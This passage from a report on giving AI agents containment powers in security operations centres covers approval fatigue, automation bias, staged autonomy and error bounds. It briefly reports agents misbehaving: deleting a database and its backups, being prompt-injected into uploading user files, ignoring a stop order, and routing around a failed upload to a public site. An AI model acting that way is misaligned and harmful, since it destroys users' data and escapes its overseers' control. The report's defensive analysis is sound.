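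Caps should count the systems affected rather than the commands. PocketOS's agent deleted a database and its backups with one command, and a single CrowdStrike file crashed millions of computers. If several agents can isolate laptops, they should share one cap. Otherwise, a faulty rule that misleads all of them could cause them to isolate several times as many laptops as one cap allows.

### Protected systems, gradual rollout and a stop control

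A protected list names the systems on which an agent may never act alone, such as the production database, the backups and the administrators' emergency accounts. A 2026 error in Microsoft's Defender antivirus shows why such lists are useful. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that, after an update on 30 April, Defender flagged legitimate root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware and removed them from some computers. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. According to Notebookcheck, Microsoft had meant to catch malware signed with stolen DigiCert certificates, but its rule was too broad.

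On 4 May, Hanspal (2026) wrote for DigiCert in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* that a corrected update was available and should automatically restore the removed root certificates. Nobody has blamed AI for the error. Well-known root certificates seldom change, so Microsoft could have required a person's approval before any update removed one.

Ordinary software outside the agent has to enforce the list, because the agent may misread an instruction in its prompt or mistake a server for a workstation. Anthropic reports that the automatic safeguard in its coding agent stops about 83% of overeager actions and misses the rest. It also found that permissions can allow more than people intend. It had let one of its agents contact Anthropic's own servers because the product needed that access, and hidden instructions in a file got the agent to upload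 a user's documents there, into an attacker's account. Permission to edit firewall rules might likewise let an agent cut off an entire office.

An attacker who can read the list of protected systems also learns where to hide. Those systems need the fastest human response, since the agent can't contain an intruder there.

Gradual rollout suits changes that will eventually reach every computer, such as detection rules, patches and new versions of the agent. The team installs the change on a few computers first, waits, and continues only if nothing breaks. CrowdStrike introduced this for its pattern files after the 2024 crash and gave customers more control over when they receive them. An hour's delay usually does little harm compared with crashing every machine.

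Some defences depend on constant updates. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, refreshes a data file for its bot detector every few minutes to respond to new bots, as Computer Weekly explains. In November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the file's size, and Cloudflare's network began to fail, according to Cloudflare (2025). The fault was in the file, not in the detector's machine-learning model. For updates this frequent, an automatic check of the file's size or a short trial on a few servers is more practical than human review.

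A stop control lets a person halt all of an agent's actions at once. It can prevent further harm but doesn't repair harm already done, just as withdrawing CrowdStrike's file didn't restart the crashed computers. The control must also keep working when the agent has made a serious mistake. During Railway's outage, customers couldn't reach their own backups because the website and software interface they needed were down. An agent that can disable any account might lock out the analysts who are supposed to stop it, so at least one of them needs an account the agent can't disable.

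### Hospitals and industrial plants

A wrong action in an office usually wastes working time. On a hospital ward it can keep nurses from seeing prescriptions, and in a chemical plant it can stop a controller while a tank is hot or under pressure. The invented figures below illustrate how far apart the thresholds can be.

| System to isolate | Cost of a wrong action | Extra loss from waiting | Threshold |
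|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Ward computer that shows prescriptions | $50,000 | $100,000 | 33% |
| Controller of a chemical process | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | 80% |

The threshold in a hospital isn't always higher, because waiting can be more dangerous there too. If ransomware is already spreading and could shut down every ward, the extra loss from waiting might be $5 million, and the threshold for the same ward computer would fall to 1%. So a hospital needs different thresholds for different situations, and has to decide beforehand who can declare that the situation has changed.

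Money is also a poor measure of harm to patients or plant workers. A hospital may reasonably forbid an agent to interrupt treatment, however likely an attack seems, and leave that decision to a clinician. A security analyst can judge whether a computer is under attack, but usually can't judge whether a patient or a chemical process can do without it. The person who approves the action should be able to reach someone who can make that second judgment.

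Preparation can reduce the harm from a mistake in these places as well. Staff on a ward with up-to-date printed prescriptions can work for a while without the computer. If a plant can run without its office network, its operators can let an agent cut the link between the two, which blocks an intruder's route to the controllers while production continues. The 1% threshold can still apply to the laptop in the hospital's billing office, as long as the inventory reliably distinguishes it from the computer on the ward.

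## Does a person who approves or supervises an agent catch its mistakes?

An approval step protects an organisation only if the reviewer rejects wrong actions. In three experiments from 2025 and 2026, people let through between 40% and 86% of the wrong verdicts or unwanted actions they reviewed. The participants ranged from security analysts to people with no software background, and their tasks differed, so no single figure applies to every SOC.

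### Automation bias

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, as when an analyst approves locking out an innocent payroll clerk. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem the software did not flag, as when an analyst agrees that an intruder's login was harmless.

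The best measurement of whether security analysts catch an agent's mistakes comes from Microsoft's phishing trial, in which Bono planted false verdicts. The table compares analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with analysts who worked without the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Agreed after seeing the verdict | Reached the same verdict without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
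| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The agent strongly influenced analysts only when it called an email harmless. When it called one malicious, the differences were small enough to be chance, and analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. Bono concludes that they did not accept these verdicts without checking. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones, probably because the emails looked suspicious to everyone. If requests for containment are similar, a human check would stop slightly fewer than half of the mistaken ones. This is a rough estimate, because Bono had only five emails that the agent wrongly called malicious.

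Trusting the agent also made analysts more accurate overall. The agent called 20 emails in each queue harmless, but one of them was malicious. At the rates above, analysts with the agent would judge about 17 of the 20 correctly, compared with 13 for analysts without it, but they would miss the malicious email far more often. Bono had told them that 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, but the warning did not prevent the bias.

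Experts doing their own work may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks that resembled their jobs, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Microsoft's participants were between these two groups, since they were professionals but the emails came from another company.

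In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, six experienced analysts at a university SOC used an AI assistant on 108 real tickets. They reused its text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%, and they deleted its recommended action from 34 reports. Often they had context that the assistant lacked. For example, its verdict was uncertain for 15 alerts about a tunnelling service that looks suspicious in isolation, but the analysts knew that students there ordinarily run such services.

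These analysts didn't accept all of the assistant's verdicts, but they made the verdict more serious on only two tickets, and most of their other changes made it less serious. Nobody independently re-examined the tickets, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have noticed an attack that the assistant had dismissed.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment on it, in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

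Fatigue explains only part of this, because even early in a session testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have read them, and others may not have recognised the danger. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an analyst in a real SOC. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

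In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with and describes the job at a level they can judge.

Many permission requests do not help people catch an agent's mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with files that AI agents handled, and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A SOC analyst has the same problem if a request names a playbook but doesn't show that running it will lock out a payroll clerk. *Let the Agent Do It?*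 (2026), which studies how software practitioners decide what to permit, recommends that requests also show whether the user can undo the action. It cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of growing trust.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. The practitioners rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks from language models. One SOC manager said that after the model has worked well for a while, people "skip the review, because it's easier, right?" A few practitioners admitted that they did not always check the output.

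Most interviewees also wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would reduce missed attacks but send reviewers more requests, most of them needless, worsening their fatigue.

### What can a reviewer check in 48 seconds?

Suppose one analyst has to approve or refuse 600 actions in an eight-hour shift. With no breaks, the analyst has 48 seconds for each action. If the analyst spends 80% of the shift on approvals, as in the earlier staffing example, that drops to about 38 seconds.

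In 48 seconds, the analyst can confirm that the request names the same account as the alert, check whether the action is reversible, and open one original record, such as the login entry. The analyst doesn't have time to repeat the agent's 25 tool calls, phone the payroll clerk or find out whether some logs never arrived. Spending ten minutes on each of 30 difficult requests would leave only about 19 seconds for each of the other 570.

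The analysts in Microsoft's trial seem to have needed about two minutes per email. The published table gives these times in seconds, but two seconds is too short to open and read the files. At two minutes each, 600 reviews would take 20 hours.

People may also not use the time they have to review an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action spent about 8 seconds on each and approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

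The benefit of the 600 approvals depends on how many mistakes the analyst catches. If 12 requests are wrong, an analyst who catches half of them prevents six wrong actions per shift. One who catches 5%, as the testers did after 50 requests, prevents about one every two shifts. At 48 seconds per request, the analyst reaches that point after 40 minutes. The 588 correct actions have to wait for approval in both cases.

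#### Fluent but wrong summaries

With so little time, a reviewer mostly reads the agent's summary and judges whether it makes sense. This is a poor way to catch a language model's mistakes, because the model can write a coherent explanation for a wrong conclusion.

The university's assistant once reported malware on a Windows computer that had only contacted a harmless website for looking up internet addresses. The detection rule flagged such contact because some malware uses these websites, and the alert linked to an example of that malware as background. The assistant mistook the example for malware found on the computer, looked it up in a malware database and wrote that the traffic matched the malware's behaviour. Each fact had a real source, but nothing connected the malware to the computer. The analyst closed the ticket as harmless.

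Adding an explanation does not necessarily help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

The university team made the assistant's work easier to check by attaching screenshots of the original web pages and log searches. Ordinary software captured them, so the model could not invent their contents. In the first four weeks, analysts had brought the assistant only three tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating its queries by hand. In the two months after the change, they brought it 105. But a screenshot shows only what a page contained. A genuine page about the malware would not have shown that the malware was on that computer, and no screenshot can show a log that the assistant never searched.

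Reviewers can also record their own verdict before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but the extra step takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A team could have time to do this for a few serious actions per shift, but not for 600.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer also needs the skill to recognise a mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the people monitoring automated systems had learned the job by doing it manually, and that their successors would not have had that practice. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies her argument to cybersecurity. In a SOC, new analysts usually learn by triaging alerts, which is the work agents take over first.

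There is little direct evidence of this loss of skill in security. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that a SOC could produce a generation of analysts unable to work without AI. But *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that, in the short term, participants who began security tasks with an AI assistant did better on later tasks without it, though some abandoned correct answers when the assistant was confidently wrong.

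The best measurements come from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so different patients or seasonal effects could explain some of the fall.

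A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the period with AI and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but the researchers found no lasting gain or loss after adjusting for differences between patients. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a modest decline.

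Investigating an intrusion is more like flying a plane than spotting a growth on a screen, which is closer to recognising a suspicious log entry. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. An analyst needs the same abilities to notice that an agent has misunderstood an attack, so a SOC should give its analysts some investigations to do from start to finish without AI.

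### Approval, live supervision and later audit

A person can check an agent's action before it happens, while it is under way or afterwards.

| Check | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | Any wrong action that the reviewer recognises, even an irreversible one | Harm while the request waits, or attacks the agent closes without asking |
| Live supervision | Damage that builds up after an action starts | Harm done before the supervisor notices and reacts |
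| Later audit | Repeats of the same mistake | Harm from the action itself |

Live supervision suits actions that people can reverse, such as the mistaken blocks in the port exercises. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which a coding agent deleted in nine seconds. An agent may also ignore an order to stop. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to ask before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A stop control therefore has to cut off the agent's access directly.

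A later audit can reveal patterns that are hard to see in single cases. When the university researchers compared all 108 tickets, they found 26 that the assistant had called uncertain and the analysts had closed as harmless. One detection rule accounted for 15 of them. Telling the assistant about the students' habits could fix them all, without analysts having to correct the verdicts one ticket at a time.

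Audit also covers alerts that an agent closes alone, which never reach an approver, but it needs simulated attacks as well as random samples.

### Three positions on human approval

#### Complete autonomy as the wrong goal

Most of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted AI to assist analysts, not replace them. Their best argument is that an agent has too little information about the organisation. One SOC manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. An agent with authority to act might have stopped the backups.

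A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) also favours human review. Of 73 attacks, human review of every alert contained 32, while automatic handling of alerts on which the model was confident contained only 17, partly because the model closed some real attacks as harmless.

The main counterargument is that real reviewers often fail to use what they know. The simulation used artificial reviewers, so it doesn't show how well people concentrate on their five-hundredth request. If people have stopped performing a check but everyone still relies on it, it may be worse than no check.

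#### AI that acts at machine speed

In *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), Aubley argues for taking AI "off the leash" so it can detect and remedy threats at machine speed. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds that companies will soon run thousands of agents, far too many for people to supervise one action at a time.

In the same simulation, the median time to contain an attack was 8.9 minutes with automatic handling. With human review it was 28.7 minutes, about as long as the average intruder takes to spread. Automatic handling also reduced human reviews from 76 a day to 6.

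About 2 of the 16 daily containment actions targeted harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. Requiring 95% confidence instead of 80% still left 1.3 wrong actions out of 14. The study recommends automatic action only where confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm.

Speed is also a much better reason to automate containment than closing alerts, because disabling an intruder's account is urgent and closing a harmless alert rarely is. A team could let an agent contain some threats immediately and still take longer to check the alerts it dismisses.

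#### Preset limits instead of approvals

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that approvals are no longer a meaningful control, citing an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. The alternative is to decide in advance what an agent may never do and have software enforce those limits. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, for example, has a category of "hard denies", actions it should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. Ordinary software enforces fixed rules equally strictly however many requests it checks, whereas a human reviewer can tire.

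It is difficult to get people to commit to such rules. Yan had one group of participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. This group blocked only 40% of unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. "Never" rules blocked everything they covered, but participants chose "never" only 16 times.

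A security team can write better rules than these participants, who had no software background and about 11 minutes for the whole study, but the team also has to maintain those rules. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

Rules also have to cover outcomes, since an agent may find another way to reach the same result. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automatic reviewer blocked it. A rule against sending internal reports outside the company would have covered this attempt, but a rule about one upload command would not have. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

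### Who answers for an unattended action?

A chief information security officer asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible when a model makes a mistake. The officer added that customers will want accountability after a criminal encrypts their files, and won't care about the technology.

At the university SOC, the analyst who closes a ticket signs the report and is responsible for it, even if the AI supplied wrong information. This is fair if the analyst had time to check the information, but an analyst with 48 seconds per decision is held responsible without having that time. Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that people feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with AI.

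No one approves an unattended action before it runs, so the organisation should name someone beforehand who will be accountable for it. The sensible choice is the person who granted the permission and can withdraw it. A contract may let the organisation recover some of its losses from the vendor, but its customers will still expect it to answer for the harm.

The person supervising an agent needs records to explain what happened. The university's assistant saves every message, tool call and raw result, and records which model and version of the instructions it used. For an unattended action, the record should also include the target, the time, the rule that permitted it and any later reversal. For an approved action, it should show what the reviewer saw and how long the decision took. If hundreds of approvals took three seconds each, an auditor can tell that the human check wasn't working.

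### What do current rules require?

Practitioners in the EU disagree about the law, and two gave Thurner and colleagues inaccurate accounts of it. One said there were no regulations "at all", and the other called the rules "showstoppers" for automation.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. But most AI in a security operations center is probably not high-risk under the Act.

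The high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers safety components, such as AI that protects a plant from physical harm. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity. So an agent that only triages alerts at a power company would fall outside this category.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) interpret the employment category broadly, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. A tool that looks for insider threats could be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it also evaluates employees for their managers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

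The oversight duty has also not yet taken effect. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the rules for employment, critical infrastructure and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027.

#### The GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that another law authorises.

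Isolating a server is not normally a decision about a person. Locking the payroll clerk out for an hour is a decision about a person, but its effect is probably too small. Suspending an employee without pay because of an agent's verdict, or cutting a customer off from a bank account, could well have a significant enough effect.

Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, a token approval does not exempt a decision from it. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have real influence over the decision and the authority to change it. An analyst who approves 600 actions in a shift might not meet that standard. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

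#### NIST's guidance

In the United States, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) applies directly to security operations, since one of its three areas is the use of AI for defence. The National Law Review notes that this part highlights human oversight as a way to stay within the law. But the December 2025 document is a preliminary draft of a voluntary framework (KPMG, 2026), so it does not oblige a SOC to have a person approve containment, although a customer could require this by contract.

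## How can a team decide which approval step to remove next?

A security team can remove approval for one action in response to one type of alert, then judge the results before considering another. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with four allied countries, recommends this kind of gradual expansion. It also recommends continuous evaluation, so that a team knows when to expand or reduce an agent's autonomy.

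### Choosing a candidate

A good candidate is an action that often waits for approval, does little harm if it is wrong, and comes up often enough to test. In the example team, people approve 360 containment actions a month. Suppose these include the following three.

| Action that needs approval | Requests a month | Time to collect 300 cases | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable an ordinary employee's account for an hour | 120 | 2.5 months | One person can't work for up to an hour |
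| Isolate an office laptop | 60 | 5 months | One person can't work until someone reconnects the laptop |
| Isolate the payroll server | 2 | 12.5 years | The payroll may stop |

The team will never collect enough cases to judge how reliably an agent isolates the payroll server. It should keep the approval step for that action and shorten the wait, for example by letting the analyst on duty decide.

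### From old cases to unattended action

If the team chooses the first action for alerts like the payroll clerk's, where a successful login follows many failures, it can proceed in five stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Investigates old alerts | People already have |
| Shadow mode | Investigates live alerts and records what it would do | People, without seeing the agent's answer |
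| Approval | Prepares each action | A person approves or refuses it |
| Limited action | Disables up to five accounts an hour, for an hour each | The agent, though a person can reverse it |
| Audit | Continues within the same limits | The agent, while people re-examine a sample of its decisions |

In a replay, the agent must not see the original verdict or anything people wrote later, or it may copy the answer. Some old verdicts will be wrong, so a second analyst should settle disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent.

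Shadow mode shows whether the agent can handle late or missing logs. The team can also measure how much time unattended action would save, by comparing when the agent would have disabled each account with when people did. The analysts shouldn't see the agent's verdicts at this stage, because the verdicts could sway them, as in Microsoft's phishing trial, and inflate their agreement with the agent.

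The agent changes nothing in shadow mode, so the team still doesn't know whether the agent's command to restore an account works. The team can find out by having the agent disable and restore a few test accounts. In the approval stage, the team then learns which requests people refuse and why, although a low refusal rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

### Anthropic's and Brockman's advice

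In its April 2026 advice to defenders, Anthropic tells a team to start with a single detection rule known to produce many false positives, rather than automate the whole queue at once. A model gets read-only access to the underlying data and records a structured disposition each time the rule fires. The team compares these dispositions with a human reviewer's for two weeks and, if the agreement rate is "tolerable", adds the next rule.

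Anthropic doesn't say what rate of disagreement is tolerable, and a single rate combines harmless alerts that the agent escalated with attacks that it dismissed. Suppose the rule fires 20 times a day, or 280 times in two weeks, and the agent and the reviewer agree on 95% of the alerts. The 14 disagreements take a few hours of work if they are harmless alerts, but the team should end the trial if they are dismissed attacks.

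Brockman recommends starting with alerts that people have already resolved. The agent reads the logs, summarises the evidence and recommends a disposition, while a person makes every decision. Next, agents comment on proposed code changes. The team then moves to live alerts, and finally lets the agent close "narrowly defined false positives" by itself. Code review is a different task from triage, so doing it well is weak evidence that an agent is ready for live alerts. Brockman says to move to the next step as confidence grows, but gives no number of cases or error rate for any step.

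A narrow definition might cover alerts caused by the company's own vulnerability scanner, from its registered address and during its scheduled hours. Ordinary software can check all three conditions before letting the agent close the alert. "Alerts that look like routine scans" would be too broad, because the agent would have to judge what looks routine.

Both sequences give the agent more alerts to read, and Brockman's also gives it more authority, but neither lets it contain a threat without a person. Anthropic leaves containment, disclosure and customer communication to people, and Brockman's sequence ends with closing alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) says his advice ends in "limited automated actions", which could include containment, but his post describes such responses only as something OpenAI does itself. A team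 that followed either sequence to the end would have a shorter queue, but the request to disable the clerk's account would still wait 30 minutes for a manager.

Sophos goes further in its managed service. Its regional security chief, Aaron Bugal, told PCQuest that automated functions review and close more than half of the company's cases, and that some reversible precautions, such as stopping a user from opening new sessions, can begin before an investigation ends. He considers the first 90 to 180 days especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. Bugal is describing the period after deployment, while Anthropic's two weeks are for a trial in which the agent only reads, so a team could reasonably do both.

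### What 300 clean cases show

Suppose the agent has handled *n* cases without an error. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 300 clean cases the bound is 1%, because an agent with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same formula to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no complications. The formula works well for more than about 30 cases.

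Each error raises the bound.

| Errors in 300 cases | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

An error rate below 1% may still be too high. The example team's agent closes 7,000 alerts a month, so 1% would be 70 wrong closures. To support a bound of 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 cases with no errors.

Those cases must also be independent. If one scheduled backup sets off 200 of the 300 alerts, the agent has made roughly the same judgement 200 times. The team then has about 101 independent cases rather than 300, and the bound would be about 3%. The team should also fix the number of cases before it starts. If it restarts the count after every error without changing anything, even a poor agent will eventually complete a run without errors.

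### Two weeks without a serious attack

The bound covers only the kind of case the agent faced. If none of the 280 alerts in a two-week trial came from an attack, the trial can't show how often the agent misses attacks.

A trial with no serious incident is quite likely. Kaspersky's *Anatomy of a Cyber World* (2026) reports that the security company's managed service generated about 400,000 alerts in 2025, which led to about 21,000 incidents. Kaspersky rated 3.8% of the incidents as high severity, or roughly one for every 500 alerts. At that rate, 280 alerts have a 57% chance of including no serious incident. The chance is higher for a rule that a team chose because it is usually wrong. Some of the high-severity incidents were security exercises that customers had arranged, so real attacks were rarer still.

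Medical researchers have a similar problem with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing treatment harms, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A SOC can ask the same about a trial that found no problems. If the only check was a tired reviewer reading the agent's summary, some attacks may have got past both the agent and the reviewer.

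### Planted attacks

A team that can't wait for real attacks can simulate them. Anthropic recommends Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small, safe tests that each imitate a known attack technique. It suggests spending an afternoon running a handful of them to see which ones the existing logs record. The team can also check whether each test raises an alert and whether the agent then escalates it.

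A few tests are enough to find gaps in the logs, but not to measure how well the agent performs. The table shows what a perfect score would mean.

| Planted attacks, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of a perfect score if the agent misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 60 | 5% | 0.2% |

For the login alert, the team could use test accounts and vary the country, the hour and what the simulated intruder does next, such as forwarding mail or opening payroll files. Thirty copies of one attack would provide little more evidence than a single copy. The test accounts need ordinary names and histories, because an agent may treat an account called "redteam-test" differently. Analysts on duty shouldn't know about the test either, but someone has to, or the company could shut down a real system in response to a planted attack.

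Planted attacks measure performance only against techniques the team thought of. An intruder may use others, so the bounds in the table are optimistic for real attacks.

### Audits of closed alerts

An audit covers what the agent did with real alerts, including kinds that nobody thought to simulate in a test. A large provider closes far too many alerts automatically for people to recheck them all. At Kaspersky, automatic processing closed more than 95,000 alerts in 2025, nearly 24% of the total.

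Peters and Hencinski (2021), of the managed security provider Expel, describe a way to sample such work. They wrote about human analysts, but a team can use the same method for an agent. Every day, software picks random items from the day and night shifts, and an inspector checks each against a fixed list. The sample sizes come from ISO 2859-1, a standard that factories use to inspect batches of goods. In their example, which uses some invented numbers, the inspector examines 20 of about 500 alerts, and the day's work passes if the inspector finds no more than four defects.

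That limit is too lenient for missed attacks. If one alert in five had a defect, a sample of 20 would still pass about 63% of the time. Expel checks whether analysts followed the right process, and a few lapses in process may be acceptable. A team could allow some incomplete notes but investigate every attack that the agent closed as harmless.

A team that reviews 20 random closures a day will have checked 300 after 15 days. If none is a missed attack, the team can estimate that missed attacks make up less than about 1% of closures. But where attacks are rare, it would probably have found none even if the agent were missing some. The team can also sample risky closures, such as those where the agent's searches returned nothing, which were a common source of missed attacks in the study by Tsegai and colleagues. It should report the two samples separately because the risky closures don't represent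 the rest.

### The Defense Factory

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of expanding autonomy in stages. Its Defense Factory is a system of agents that finds software vulnerabilities, tests them, assigns them to the responsible teams and prepares fixes. A SOC can expand autonomy the same way, but it can't assume the same error rates, because Defense Factory doesn't handle live attacks.

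The project grew out of an emergency effort in which more than 250 people examined over 100 service areas. They started with small batches and human review, then removed repeated manual steps as the results improved. OpenAI writes that it expanded the agents' workload separately from their power to make changes. For example, the agents eventually wrote all the patches, but people still reviewed them before deployment.

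A SOC might let an agent investigate alerts from 50 detection rules but close alerts from only one. If the agent misjudges an alert from the other 49, an analyst loses some reading time, and the team collects evidence on all 50 rules at once.

OpenAI also held back permissions when it found problems. Agents had been sending findings to engineering teams, but OpenAI paused this until the agents got better at recognising duplicates, which made up 37% of all findings. Later, follow-up checks showed that engineers had merged some fixes that had not yet reached every running system. OpenAI let agents comment on fixes they had confirmed, but did not let them reopen issues automatically because it was still working out how to allow for deployment delays.

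#### Three success figures

| Published figure | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| 90.6% accepted ownership | Assignments that teams accepted | Whether the team fixed the problem |
| 0.81% false positives after runtime validation | Wrong findings that survived a test on running software | Real flaws that the test failed to reproduce |
| 0.53% rolled-back fixes | Fixes that engineers withdrew | Fixes that left the flaw open or never reached every system |

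OpenAI cautions that accepted work does not prove that the problem was fixed. It is also unclear whether the 90.6% includes the ambiguous cases that people handled.

In runtime validation, an agent tries to exploit a suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the software. Agents reproduced 19.5% of findings this way. Out of 1,000 findings, that would be 195, of which one or two would be false if the 0.81% refers to reproduced findings. The other 805 could include harmless code, flaws that need unusual conditions, and findings whose tests never ran properly. OpenAI worked to distinguish failed tests from findings that didn't reproduce, but it doesn't say how many of the unreproduced findings were real flaws. In a SOC, the unreproduced findings would correspond to the alerts that an agent closes.

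The rollback rate mainly shows how rarely fixes caused problems, not how often they worked, because nobody has a reason to withdraw a patch that does nothing. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of fixes. A rate of 0.53% could mean one rollback among 189 fixes, which would put the upper bound on the true rate at 2.5%, or ten among about 1,900, which would put it at 0.9%.

In November, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) reported that OpenAI now offers the Defense Factory to customers as a preview. Engineers still review and test each patch before it is added to the code. OpenAI automated investigation, labelling and routing first, and has kept the approval step that protects running systems.

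### When to withdraw autonomy

A team grants an agent a permission based on tests of a particular model with particular data. The team needs to decide in advance what the agent may still do when either changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend setting rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and saving versions that the team can restore. A team could start with these four rules.

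| Event | Immediate response | Condition for restoring the permission |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its tools change | The new version runs in shadow mode while the old one carries on, or people decide if the old one is gone | The new version passes replayed cases and planted attacks |
| A log source is new or changes format | People approve actions and closures for the alert types that use it | The agent finds planted events in the new logs |
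| Errors exceed a preset number, or the agent dismisses a serious attack | The agent returns to shadow mode for that alert type | The team finds the cause and repeats the trial |
| The AI provider has an outage | Alerts go to people, most urgent first | The service is stable and people have checked any urgent backlog |

#### Model updates and new logs

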